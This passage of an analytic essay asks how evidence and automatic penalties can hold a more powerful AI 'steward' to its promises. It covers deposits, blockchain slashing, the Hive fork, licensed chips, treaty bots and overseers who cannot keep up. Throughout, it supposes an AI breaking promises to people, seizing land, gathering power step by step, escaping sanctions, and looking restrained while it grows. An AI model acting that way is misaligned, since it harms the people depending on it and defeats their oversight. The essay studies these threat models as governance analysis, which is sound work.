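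Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. They say that they don't specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent, and they also leave open who runs the system and what triggers a response. This is a reasonable limit for a technical study, but some of the study's conclusions depend on what it leaves out. They consider misuse of monitored chips a solvable problem, partly because the operator of a monitored facility can always cut the power to every chip from a single point. At Yongbyon, inspectors also had continuous access and the plant was shut down, but the North Korean government was able to restart it because it controlled the site.

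Most national AI institutes would be unable to respond either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which have no enforcement powers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the AI safety and evaluation institutes it looks at has any. Outright bans on dangerous uses of AI have the opposite gap, because courts can punish offenders but may never hear about the offence. The survey finds that these bans mostly appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, and rely on complaints, ordinary police work or bad publicity to reveal breaches. The institutes can examine AI models and pass their findings to bodies with more power, so they and the courts could make up for each other's weaknesses if a law connected them.

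### Pledges that companies can withdraw

Some of the best-known limits on AI are companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

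Anthropic announced the change, and anyone could compare the old and new texts, so detecting it didn't require cryptography. The company had always been free to revise the policy, so it arguably didn't break a promise. Staff, customers and politicians could object, but none of them could hold the company to the earlier version. The announcement still helped people who had been relying on the pledge, because they learned that they had to look for protection elsewhere. Similarly, a steward that cared about its reputation for honesty could publicly repeal its promise to the town the day before sending the trucks.

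The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has a different weakness. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

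Under these terms, a company could ignore even excellent evidence from an auditor. The auditor's report could still have consequences outside the accord. If the company failed the audit but told the public it had passed, it might be guilty of deceiving its customers, which US authorities can punish under ordinary consumer law. Investors might sue, and legislators might use the findings to write a law. All of this depends on the auditor being able to publish its findings.

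Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that uses a prohibited form of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the limit is €15 million or 3%. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission had the power to fine these providers from 2 August 2026.

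A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million for a general-purpose model. If skipping a required safety assessment would bring in an extra €400 million, a two in three chance of being caught and fined the full amount is enough to deter the company. If releasing the model early would bring in €1 billion, the fine can't deter it even when detection is certain. To deter that, the Commission would have to withdraw the model from the market or threaten to.

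Lawmakers can also delay the duties that a fine would enforce. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until those dates, evidence that a company falls short of the duties can't lead to a fine under them.

The EU's power over a company is limited by how much the company wants to do business there. If a developer earns 2% of its revenue in Europe, a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue is more than it earns there in a year, so it might prefer to close its European offices and leave. The EU could seize whatever it left behind, but EU courts would have little power over a company that had already moved its staff, money and computers elsewhere.

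## Penalties that trigger automatically

If a company had paid a deposit before it started selling in Europe, the EU could still punish it after it moved out of reach. A built-in penalty like this seems to answer the argument that evidence protects people only if somebody has power over the promisor. The promisor gives up its ability to escape punishment while it still has a reason to do so, and nobody has to be strong or united enough to punish it later.

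Whether an automatic penalty works depends on what the promisor puts at stake, what triggers the loss, who or what imposes it, and what keeps that person or device working once the promisor wants it to fail.

### The party that quits first

Cryptographers turned to deposits because a party can quit a protocol before it finishes. Suppose the steward and the town council toss a coin to decide whether district 3 or district 5 loses power this winter. They are far apart, so the steward commits to 0 or 1, the council announces 0 or 1, and the steward opens its commitment. District 3 loses power if the numbers match, and district 5 does if they differ.

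The steward knows the result as soon as it hears the council's number. If it wants district 5 to lose power and the result is district 3, it can refuse to open the commitment. If the council then tosses a coin of its own, district 5 loses power three times in four, because the steward gets a second chance whenever the first result is district 3. The council could announce that a refusal counts as district 3, but then a steward that secretly preferred district 3 could get that result every time by refusing.

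Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol between two parties can remove this advantage completely. At every step, each side has a result it would declare if the other quit at that moment. Before the two sides exchange any messages, these results can match only by luck, but by the end of an honest toss they should always match. Some message in between must therefore make a match more likely, and a party that checks its own result and quits at the right moment can bias the other side's result.

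If honest parties always agree at the end, at least one of them can shift the other's chance of some result away from 50% by

1 ÷ (8r + 2)

or more, where r is the number of rounds of messages. That is 10 percentage points with one round and about 1.2 with ten, so extra rounds shrink the advantage but never remove it. Cleve extended the result to any group in which half the members may cheat together. Groups with an honest majority can do better, but the town and the steward are a group of two.

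### Making the quitter pay

Bentov and Kumaresan, in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, accept that a party can quit and make it pay a sum agreed in advance. Suppose reading the result of the toss takes two keys. The council has one, the steward has the other, and each deposits 100 coins under these rules:

1. The steward's deposit goes to the council if the council publishes its key by noon.
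2. The council's deposit goes to the steward if the steward publishes both keys by evening.
3. A deposit that nobody claims in time goes back to its owner.

If both sides publish, they have swapped deposits. If the council publishes but the steward reads the result and goes silent, the council keeps the steward's 100 and gets its own 100 back. If the council never publishes, nobody learns the result and nobody loses anything.

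A missed deadline triggers the penalty, and a computer can check for one without judging anyone's motives. Earlier schemes needed a bank that both sides trusted completely. Bentov and Kumaresan instead use the Bitcoin network, where many independent computers process the payments. The victim gets money but not necessarily the result. Bentov and Kumaresan say the method works only if the parties set the right penalty amount.

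Setting the size of a deposit is harder when the stakes vary. Suppose the steward promises not to move the town and is certain to lose a deposit of 100 after a breach. If the land is worth 10, breaking the promise leaves the steward 90 worse off. If someone finds a mineral under the town that makes the land worth 1,000, the steward gains 900 by breaking it. The town could ask for a deposit of more than 1,000, but the steward would have to lock that up for as long as the promise lasted. One deposit may also have to cover several promises. If the same 100 backs promises to twelve towns whose land is worth 10 each, the steward gains 20 by breaking them all at once.

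So far we have assumed that losing 100 coins costs the steward 100. But if the steward makes nearly everything, the residents have to spend the coins in its shops. At the old prices, it has to hand over 100 coins' worth of goods. If it doubles its prices, it hands over half as many goods, and if it stops accepting the coins, it loses nothing.

| Real cost of losing the deposit | Breach worth 10 | Breach worth 1,000 |
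|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 worse off | 900 better off |
| 50 | 40 worse off | 950 better off |
| 0 | 10 better off | 1,000 better off |

A deposit of something the steward can't make would keep its value better. For example, the steward could store a year's supply of precision parts in the neighbouring city, which would keep them if the steward broke its promise. This would only work if the city could stop the steward from taking the parts back.

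Azouvi and Hicks describe a similar weakness in cryptocurrencies. Designers can balance the rewards and penalties inside a system but overlook bribes and political motives from outside it. A steward that wanted the town gone for reasons unrelated to money might not care about the deposit.

### Slashing

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in sync without a central operator. Some blockchains take deposits from the people who run them. On Ethereum, one of the largest, participants called validators deposit the network's currency, ether, for the right to vote on what goes into the ledger. This arrangement is called proof of stake. A validator that votes for two conflicting versions of the ledger may be helping someone spend the same money twice. The offence resembles a log operator signing two different tree heads, and the evidence is also two signatures that anyone can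 compare.

The penalty is called slashing. In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017), an early design for Ethereum, the offender loses its entire deposit. The current rules are milder for a validator that offends alone. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, from Ethereum's website, a slashing goes like this for a validator with 32 ether:

1. Another validator puts the evidence into the ledger and earns a small reward.
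2. The network destroys 0.0078125 ether of the offender's deposit and begins removing the offender, which takes 36 days.
3. On day 18 it destroys a further amount, which is larger if the network has slashed many other validators around the same time.

The further amount, as a percentage of each offender's deposit, is roughly three times the offenders' combined share of all the ether on deposit. If the offenders hold 1% of the total, a validator with 32 ether loses about 3% of its deposit, or just under 1 ether. If they hold 10%, it loses about 9.6 ether. According to an analysis by mikeneuder, the penalties are meant to take everything from validators who join an attack involving a third or more of the total. A validator that breaks the rules by accident usually does so alone, while an attack needs many validators at once.

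Most slashing so far has punished accidents. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counts 414 slashed validators by February 2024, out of about 1.17 million that had ever made a deposit. Consensys, which sells staking services, believes all of them were operating errors. SSV Network reports that 39 more validators lost ether in September 2025 because a company doing maintenance had left the same keys active on two systems. The rule worked as written, but it applies whether or not the breach was deliberate. The lack of deliberate offenders could mean that slashing deters attacks, or that few people have had much to gain from one.

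Ethereum's trigger is also unusually simple. A program can compare two signatures, but it can't detect whether residents left their homes against their will. Someone would have to report that to the program, and whoever made the report would effectively decide whether the steward lost its deposit.

### When the offenders run the ledger

*Bitcoin Staking* (2024) warns that identifying the validators responsible for a violation does not ensure that they will be slashed (lose their deposits).

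*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out when a network can take an attacker's deposit without harming honest participants. There must be proof of who was responsible, honest participants must receive it before the attacker withdraws its money, and they must then agree on a corrected ledger. Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawing deposits gives the proof more time to spread before the attacker can withdraw.

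Budish and colleagues prove that a network can meet all three conditions against an attacker with less than two thirds of the deposits if honest participants stay active and messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol can guarantee any penalty once the attacker holds a third of the deposits. That would be a serious problem for the town if its messages to other cities travelled over the steward's network.

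They also distinguish targeted punishment from "scorched earth" punishment, which hurts honest participants as much as the attacker. For example, an attack might destroy confidence in a currency, so the attacker's coins lose their value along with everyone else's.

Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, argue that slashing fails against a large enough group of validators because the validators themselves have to record the penalty before it takes effect. In an ordinary loan, the bank seizes the collateral, but here "the enforcer is the defendant". They prove that validators who care only about profit can look for accomplices without risking their deposits, however small the gain and however large the deposits. Their result relies on an idealised model and a very large coalition, and it leaves out the losses the attackers would suffer if the currency crashed. They still consider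 slashing useful against carelessness, but say that protection from such a coalition has to come from outside the protocol.

In one outside remedy, sometimes called social slashing, users abandon the attackers' version of the ledger and continue with a copy in which the attackers have no deposits. The blockchain company Helius says that another network, Solana, has always relied on this method but has never slashed a validator.

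### How Hive left Steem

Users of the blogging network Steem did something similar in 2020. Steem's users elected the operators who ran its blockchain, with votes weighted by how many coins each user had staked. Steemit, the company that launched the network, held roughly a fifth of all the coins and had said it would use them to develop the network, not to vote.

In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought Steemit. The elected operators feared that he would use its coins to take control, so they changed the software to freeze them. Sun objected that they had blocked property he had lawfully bought. On 2 March, three large exchanges voted for his candidates with coins that customers had left with them. Those votes, together with his allies' votes, replaced the leading operators and ended the freeze. Everyone could see the votes on the public ledger,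 but that didn't give the old operators their positions back.

On 20 March, the opponents launched a new blockchain called Hive. They copied the balances from Steem but left out Steemit's holding and some accounts that had supported the takeover. Sun kept control of Steem but had no power over Hive.

Several things made this possible. The software was open and could run on ordinary rented computers, and anybody could download the ledger. The network's main asset was its writers and readers, who could move together, and exchanges were willing to trade the new coin. The users could take most of what they valued with them, so they didn't have to defeat Sun.

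The users who left Steem for Hive couldn't take everything with them. In May, Steem's new operators seized coins worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, including those of prominent Hive supporters. The town's residents would have to leave much more behind, because copying the land register and starting a new one without the steward wouldn't take the land away from it.

### Keys that erase themselves

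A bank's tamper-responsive security module penalizes tampering automatically, using a battery-powered circuit to erase its keys when someone opens the case. This is meant to make stealing the module pointless, since the thief gets no keys and the bank can restore them from a backup elsewhere.

The same design could penalize the steward for attacking the town. Suppose the steward encrypts the designs for its next generation of machines and puts the only key in a module in the town hall. If its trucks break in, the module erases the key, and the steward loses the designs because even the most powerful computer can't feasibly decrypt them without it. If redoing the work would cost 30, this deters the steward from taking land worth 10, but not land worth 50.

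The residents would have to be sure that the key was the only one. The steward can prove that it has a file, but not that it has no second copy. The penalty also shrinks as the steward gets better at redoing the work. An accidental erasure, perhaps after an earthquake, would destroy the designs even if the steward had kept its promise.

Scher and Thiergart describe similar protection for AI chips, in which a secure processor sits beside an AI chip and can control which other chips it communicates with. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

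### Chips that need permission to keep running

A secure processor could also require a licence. The chip would run only while it had a recent message, signed by an outside authority, allowing it to operate for a fixed time or number of calculations. The promisor puts the use of its computers at stake. When the licence runs out, the chip carries out the penalty by stopping.

This makes punishment much easier because the enforcer doesn't have to act. The neighbouring city would stop signing licences and wouldn't need to send machines to save the town.

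The length of the licence then matters. Suppose the steward's machines will finish demolishing the town in six hours, the city needs three hours to decide, and each licence lasts four hours. If the city keeps renewing licences while it deliberates, the chips may run for seven hours, long enough to finish the demolition. If it suspends renewals as soon as an order to move the town appears in the log, the chips stop within about four hours. Very short licences would stop the chips sooner, but a brief fault in the city's equipment could then shut down every chip.

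Whoever signs the licences also gains a great deal of power. A dishonest official in the city could threaten to stop the steward's computers unless it paid him. To prevent this, five cities could each hold a signing key, and the chips could accept any licence signed by three of them. No single city could then shut down the chips, but any three could do so by refusing to sign.

The cities might hesitate to refuse a licence, though, because the steward's computers also run the farms that feed them. Refusal would shut down the farms too, unless they had separate chips with their own licences.

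Licences give the cities leverage only while the steward needs licensed chips. If the steward can build a factory and make unlicensed ones, the signing keys give the cities no more leverage than the cooling crews had by striking after their replacements arrived.

### An enforcer that the parties build together

An automatic device can follow only simple rules, so it can't judge whether a flood justified moving the town. The parties could instead build an AI system to interpret and enforce their agreement. guive calls such a system a treaty bot in *The case for AI property rights*. The treaty bot might control a deposit or the signing key for chip licences, with instructions to act only after examining the evidence.

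The joint arbitrator that Leskelä describes would verify promises without punishing anyone. If several AI systems of similar capability build it together, each can watch the others closely enough to be fairly confident that nobody has secretly biased it. Leskelä thinks the burden might be manageable in the long run if they need the arbitrator only for an unstable early period, until they have settled their most important agreements.

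The town and the steward aren't similarly capable. guive points out that one party could hide a back door in a treaty bot, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to design the system or inspect it properly. If the steward writes most of the design and the residents understand only a small part of it, their signature means little. The residents could insist on a design they can understand, but a system that simple might not be able to interpret the promise.

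Scher and Thiergart mention that countries could build AI systems to refuse orders that violate their agreements. The AI system would then enforce the agreement itself, by not carrying out the violation. They think this is probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones, for the same reasons that making such systems safe is hard in general.

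To punish the steward, a treaty bot must control something the steward can't take back. Leskelä notes that once a central power can punish everyone, the situation is no longer one of several independent powers. Hobbes would have called such a power the sovereign. The residents would then depend on the treaty bot's good behaviour and would need a reason to trust it more than the steward.

### Replacing power or storing it

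The best argument that these devices replace rival power is that they can outlast the people who installed them. Leskelä gives the example of Soviet systems that could presumably launch a nuclear counterattack on sensor readings alone. An attacker that destroyed the Soviet leadership might still have suffered retaliation, with nobody left to order it. An erased key is an even better example because it requires no weapons. Once the only key is gone, it makes no difference how much stronger the steward is than the town.

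Automatic penalties also remove many of the reasons people fail to respond. A city can't lose its nerve or accept a bribe over a decision it no longer has to make. Removing the decision makes the threat credible, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have had no one to make that judgment.

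The devices arguably store rival power, because someone had to put something beyond the promisor's control before each one could work. The Soviet Union could retaliate automatically only because it had already built the missiles. Slashing needs independent validators to record the penalty, and chip licences need somebody other than the promisor to hold the keys. In the broad sense of the term, then, a working device is itself a form of rival power, even if its owners have become weak.

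The second reading fits most of these cases better, but the devices can still be useful. A town that will soon be weak can gain a lot by storing power while it has some. During the four months when the steward still needs the cooling crews, the council could demand that it run its trucks on licensed chips from an independent factory. If the steward would need six years to make its own chips, and the cities could protect the signing keys until then, the council would have leverage for six years instead of four months. The council would have to make this demand before the four months ended, because after that the steward would have no reason to accept.

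## When the AI is stronger than everyone it made promises to

Suppose the council lets the four months pass without demanding anything. The steward now runs its own cooling plant, makes its own chips and parts, and has passed Boix and Svolik's threshold for ruling without allies. If it sent the trucks, the residents would still have proof of the breach within minutes, but no group of towns could stop it or punish it.

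Somebody might still act on proof of a breach. People may keep a legal right to overrule the steward, other AI systems may dislike what it did, and the steward itself may not want to break its promises.

### Overseers who cannot keep up

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. To see what happens when that isn't the case, Rost compares existing institutions with an imagined AI system that far exceeds human abilities and governs within constitutional limits.

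Rost divides accountability into transparency (outsiders can see what an institution does and why), answerability (it has to justify itself to somebody) and sanctionability (somebody can impose consequences). In a central bank, one of these can be weak while the others still work. The bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. They can do this because they and their advisers understand enough economics to judge the results.

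When a governor is far more capable than its overseers, Rost expects all three parts to fail together, because each depends on that independent judgement. Suppose the council asks why the steward closed a pumping station, and the steward replies with a model of the whole river basin that no human can follow. The council can't tell whether this answer is an excuse, so it doesn't know whether a penalty would be fair.

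Better tools for reading the steward's reasoning would help if the reasoning were hidden, but not if people could see every step and still not follow it. The council could judge the steward by its results, as patients judge surgeons. But if the steward runs every hospital, nobody knows how many patients would have died if someone else had run them, and the steward can influence the statistics people use to judge it.

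Cryptographic evidence weakens part of this argument, because people can check a signature without being as intelligent as the steward. They can therefore check a simple promise about visible acts, such as never moving people against their will, for longer than they can check a promise to govern in their interest.

Sanctions can also fail because people who understand a breach lack the power to stop it. The residents facing the trucks know exactly what is wrong but have no off switch. A council might have a working switch and not know when to use it. A legal power to overrule the AI system means little without the practical ability to do so. Rost considers sanctions the most tractable of the three parts, but notes that they work only if the system can't get around them.

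Rome gave its dictators full authority for at most six months. Rost cites Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he stayed. Later emergency powers often remained in force after the emergency had ended.

The steward could also gain power without breaking any promise. It might run the water supply so well that the council asks it to run the schools, then the courts. Each transfer would be lawful and logged, so a search for breaches would find none, but the council might end up unable to take back any of the powers it had handed over.

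One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler that people can't understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that the failures may show gaps in the theory. The analysis assumes a single AI system that at least tries to do its job, and Rost leaves open whether several systems could check one another.

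### Whether a kind steward leaves people free

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with you at will. Under this definition, the residents can lose freedom even if the steward never sends the trucks, whereas they would seem to have lost nothing if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

*Digital Domination* (2025) illustrates the idea with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. The slave will probably also try to please the master so that he continues not to interfere. Residents who stop criticising the steward as a precaution would be doing the same. Rost points out that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent AI governor dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions.

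*The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Pettit's distinction between being more or less invulnerable to interference and escaping it "because the powers that be quite like you". It applies this distinction to a human veto over an AI system. People who could use their veto but see no need to are in a different position from people whose veto would have no effect, even though neither group uses it. The steward's log might reassure the residents that the steward still likes them, but it wouldn't make them any less vulnerable to interference.

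Some philosophers reject Pettit's account and defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference. A resident who lives to ninety without interference might reasonably doubt that she lacked anything. If what matters is the chance that the steward will interfere, good evidence about its motives could make her almost as secure as an army would. But evidence can't make her free unless she and her neighbours can act on it, if Pettit is right.

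The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution that dominates, for instance by replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate. Rost notes that it isn't obvious what to reform when the domination comes from the difference in ability itself. Pettit developed his account for people who are roughly equals, and Rost thinks the AI case needs new theory.

### Why other AI systems might defend human property

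The residents might be better protected by other AI systems, even ones that don't care about them. According to guive, AI systems that own property have a selfish reason to protect everyone's property. If a group of them seized what humans own, each would have to wonder whether its own property would be seized next. They would then invest less, so there would be less to buy. That prospect could restrain them even after human labour had become worthless.

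Alaska, guive's example, has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war against Alaska. They refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but guive thinks the main reason is that seizing Alaska's wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect their property. On this view, people needn't worry much about what the robots want, as long as the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

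The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly 20% of their income to support old people they have never met, because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. But retired people can vote, and the government still depends on workers who expect to retire. A reader replied to Patel that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example.

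Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that the same law would cover both humans and AI systems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that we don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and take ours without seeing any contradiction.

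They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say how the arrangement would end, but they expect humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. By analogy, laws that leave most of the world to humans much weaker than the AIs would not last.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build an enforcer. If so, they wouldn't need to judge the steward by how it treated the town. guive is less sure, because trained networks are opaque even to themselves, and even fully rational parties can hide information or fail to bind their future selves. If AI systems still have to predict each other's behaviour from past actions, an AI that steals from humans gives the others reason to distrust it.

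A public log might make matters worse for the town here. The other AI systems could check every entry and see that the steward had broken its word only to humans, so they would have less reason to expect it to break its promises to them. Other merchants in Constantinople could likewise carry on trading after attacks that hit only the Genoese. Vague rumours of a broken promise might give the other systems more reason for caution than an exact record of who was harmed.

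guive's best reply is that the boundary between those with rights and those without might not fall neatly between humans and machines. If the stronger AI systems decide that only those who coordinate well have rights, the weaker systems could lose theirs next. guive gives the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach, whose property is safe from Amazon although Amazon is far better organised. But Amazon and the man share courts and a police force that neither controls.

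Guive's historical cases also support both sides. In the nineteenth century the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and sent them to Oklahoma. Guive says this made it harder for other tribes to trust American offers and worsened later wars. These consequences hurt the United States but did not save the Cherokees' land. Guive considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests, because its people had very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with. On this evidence, Guive expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI systems join the existing economy gradually.

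The argument has one explicit exception, which covers the town's case. Guive accepts that if a single AI system can defeat everyone by itself, no other agent is left to learn a lesson from the theft. Guive gives a 5 to 10% chance that AI systems will improve their own software fast enough to produce a sudden leap, which might lead to such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one AI system will come to dominate.

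### Trade with people who have little to sell

A steward with no equals might still want to trade with the residents. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They expect humans and capable AI systems to fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

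Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other wouldn't solve this, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They are more hopeful about many small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A court can enforce each one, and together they may become worth more than anything either side could seize.

In their example, a side that attacks while the other stays peaceful gets 5,000 once, and each ordinary trade is worth 3 to both sides. After 1,667 trades, trade has yielded more than the attack. The example ignores discounting, which can change the result. If the weight on the future is 0.9, as in the earlier examples, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 30 today. The weight has to be above 0.9994 for trade to be worth more than an attack.

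That is less demanding than it looks if trades are frequent. With one trade a day, a daily weight of 0.9994 compounds to a yearly weight of about 0.8, which a steward that plans for centuries would easily exceed. The steward would still have to expect the trades to remain worth 3.

Residents could stay valuable to the steward even if it is better than people at everything. Suppose the steward is short of computing power. Its robot can mend a pump using an hour of computing that would otherwise produce research worth 10. A resident takes all day to mend it, but accepts food that costs the steward 2, so the steward saves 8 by hiring her. Economists call this comparative advantage, and better AI doesn't automatically remove it.

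Salib and Goldstein's incentive for peace does disappear if people use up a resource the steward is short of and have nothing worth more to offer in return. Suppose the steward needs more energy, and the energy that keeps the resident fed and warm for a day could produce research worth 15. The steward then does better to mend the pump itself and use that energy for research. Without the incentive, Hanson's retirees and guive's property owners would have to rely on the law alone.

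Trade would also give the steward more reason to keep the residents useful than to preserve their town. If it needed pump mechanics, it would have a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but it might prefer them to live near the pumps rather than in the town.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that threats can't deter an AI system that owns nothing and already expects humans to shut it down, because it has nothing to lose. If it can own property and pursue its own goals, a court can take something from it. This would help with an AI system that the courts can control, but the steward owns nearly everything and no court can take its property away.

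### What evidence does for a steward that means well

A steward that wants to keep its promise needs no deterring, but the records still have uses.

They can show the steward its own mistakes. Suppose a sensor indicates that a dam above the town is about to burst, and the steward orders an evacuation over the residents' objections. An engineer in the town reads the order in the log and sees that it relies on a sensor her team removed last week. She tells the steward, which checks and turns the evacuation trucks around, even though she has no power to make it do so. Remote attestation could similarly alert the steward to a truck somebody else had hacked.

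Records can also help people plan. Suppose a farmer can plant olive trees that cost 10 today and will be worth 20 to her in ten years if she still lives there. Ignoring discounting, planting pays if her chance of staying is above 50%. If she fears a 10% chance of removal each year, her chance of staying is about 35%, so she doesn't plant. If years of clean records reduce her fear to 5% a year, the chance rises to about 60% and she plants. She may be wrong to feel safer, though, because a steward waiting for a better moment to take the land would produce the same clean records.

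A well-meaning steward also has reason to worry that it may change for the worse. Rost notes that institutions often decay in ways that are hard to see from inside. Greater analytical ability doesn't solve this if the decay affects the AI system's own goals, because the system would use its altered goals to judge the change.

The steward could ask outsiders to watch for changes in its willingness to move people. In its first year, it would answer a thousand questions about when it may do so, and the residents would keep the fingerprint of its answers. They would ask the same questions again each year. If it refused 990 of the proposed removals at first but only 900 ten years later, it has become more willing to move people.

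The residents would still have to work out what the change meant. The steward might have learned something about floods, or it might care less about the town. If it still cares, it can investigate and correct itself. But a steward that has stopped caring can say it knows better now, and the residents still couldn't tell why it had changed. Drift is therefore easiest to fix while it is small, because the steward still has most of its motives for correcting it.

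Each replacement gives the steward a natural time to check that its successor still cares about the promise. If the steward replaces itself a hundred times, and each replacement has a 1% chance of permanently losing that concern, the chance that it survives all hundred is about 37%. If each version tests its successor before handing over, and catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Evidence helps here because the old version can enforce the promise by refusing to give up control to a successor that fails the test.

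The protection in all these cases comes from the steward's wish to keep its word. The records help the steward maintain that wish and act on it with better information, but they can't create it. The residents therefore need to know as much as possible about the steward's motives before they depend on them.

### Evidence before power changes hands

When the steward first offered protection, the town could still refuse. Suppose the residents value life under a steward that keeps its promises at 50, life under one that breaks them at −200, and refusing at 0. If they think there is a 10% chance that the steward will break its promises, accepting is worth 25 on average, so they accept.

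Now suppose they can test it first, with attested software and a trial in one district. The test catches half the stewards that would break their promises and never fails an honest one. If they accept only after a pass, the average rises to 35. The evidence makes them better off even though nobody can punish the steward, because stewards that fail the test never get the power. At this stage, the residents themselves hold rival power in the broad sense of the term.

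The calculation depends on the test catching some dishonest stewards. If they all recognise the trial and behave well, the residents learn nothing from a pass, and the figure returns to 25. The residents might do worse than that if they give up their own food stores and police because of the pass. A gradual handover limits this risk, provided the town can take back what it has handed over.

Governments could face a similar problem with one another. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might attack the United States to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. They stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but that fear of it could still be dangerous.

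A promise may not be credible for two reasons. The first, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt a country today may not matter to it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The second, called the type shift problem, is that the leaders who make the promise may leave office or change their minds once dominance is within reach. So a country could be completely honest about its current intentions and still fail to reassure others about what it will do later.

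This makes many ordinary signals weak. A government planning to dominate others would be willing to spend as much on friendly gestures as a peaceful one, since it has even more to gain if other countries leave it alone. In Patell and Guest's model, other countries therefore can't use such gestures to tell the two apart. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to exceed the gain from dominance, and loss of reputation alone probably wouldn't. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may no longer be able to.

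Patell and Guest suggest two measures that could start soon: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI model should behave, and auditing any attempt to remove it. This would be most convincing if the model reliably refused orders to attack, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. Other countries would also need to know that there was no secret model. Even a model that refused to design weapons might invent a material that engineers could use in them, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

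Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress a firmer role before a first strike. American law requires the president to report the use of force within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. An attack by AI-controlled weapons could be over before the first deadline. A 2014 reform bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not cover a short attack carried out by machines.

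Under Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas, the promisor would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay there indefinitely, which avoids the problem of a promisor waiting to get its deposit back and then attacking. But the United States might be able to build replacements or take the chips back by force, and Patell and Guest doubt that it would agree to any such scheme today.

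But partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 40 in a war to prevent that. It has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. Measures that lower its estimate from 50% to 30% would prevent the war, even though the rival still doesn't trust the promise. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether the advantage is possible, who will get it and how the winner would use it. They think a credible promise is very difficult to make if everyone is confident that the United States will become dominant and wants to abuse its position.

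The town could use the same reasoning while its neighbours still have some power. If the steward shows them credible evidence of restraint early on, they may not feel they have to attack it. But the steward might want to look restrained whether or not it is, because each neighbour that decides to wait gives it more time to grow.

### The dangers of keeping a rival

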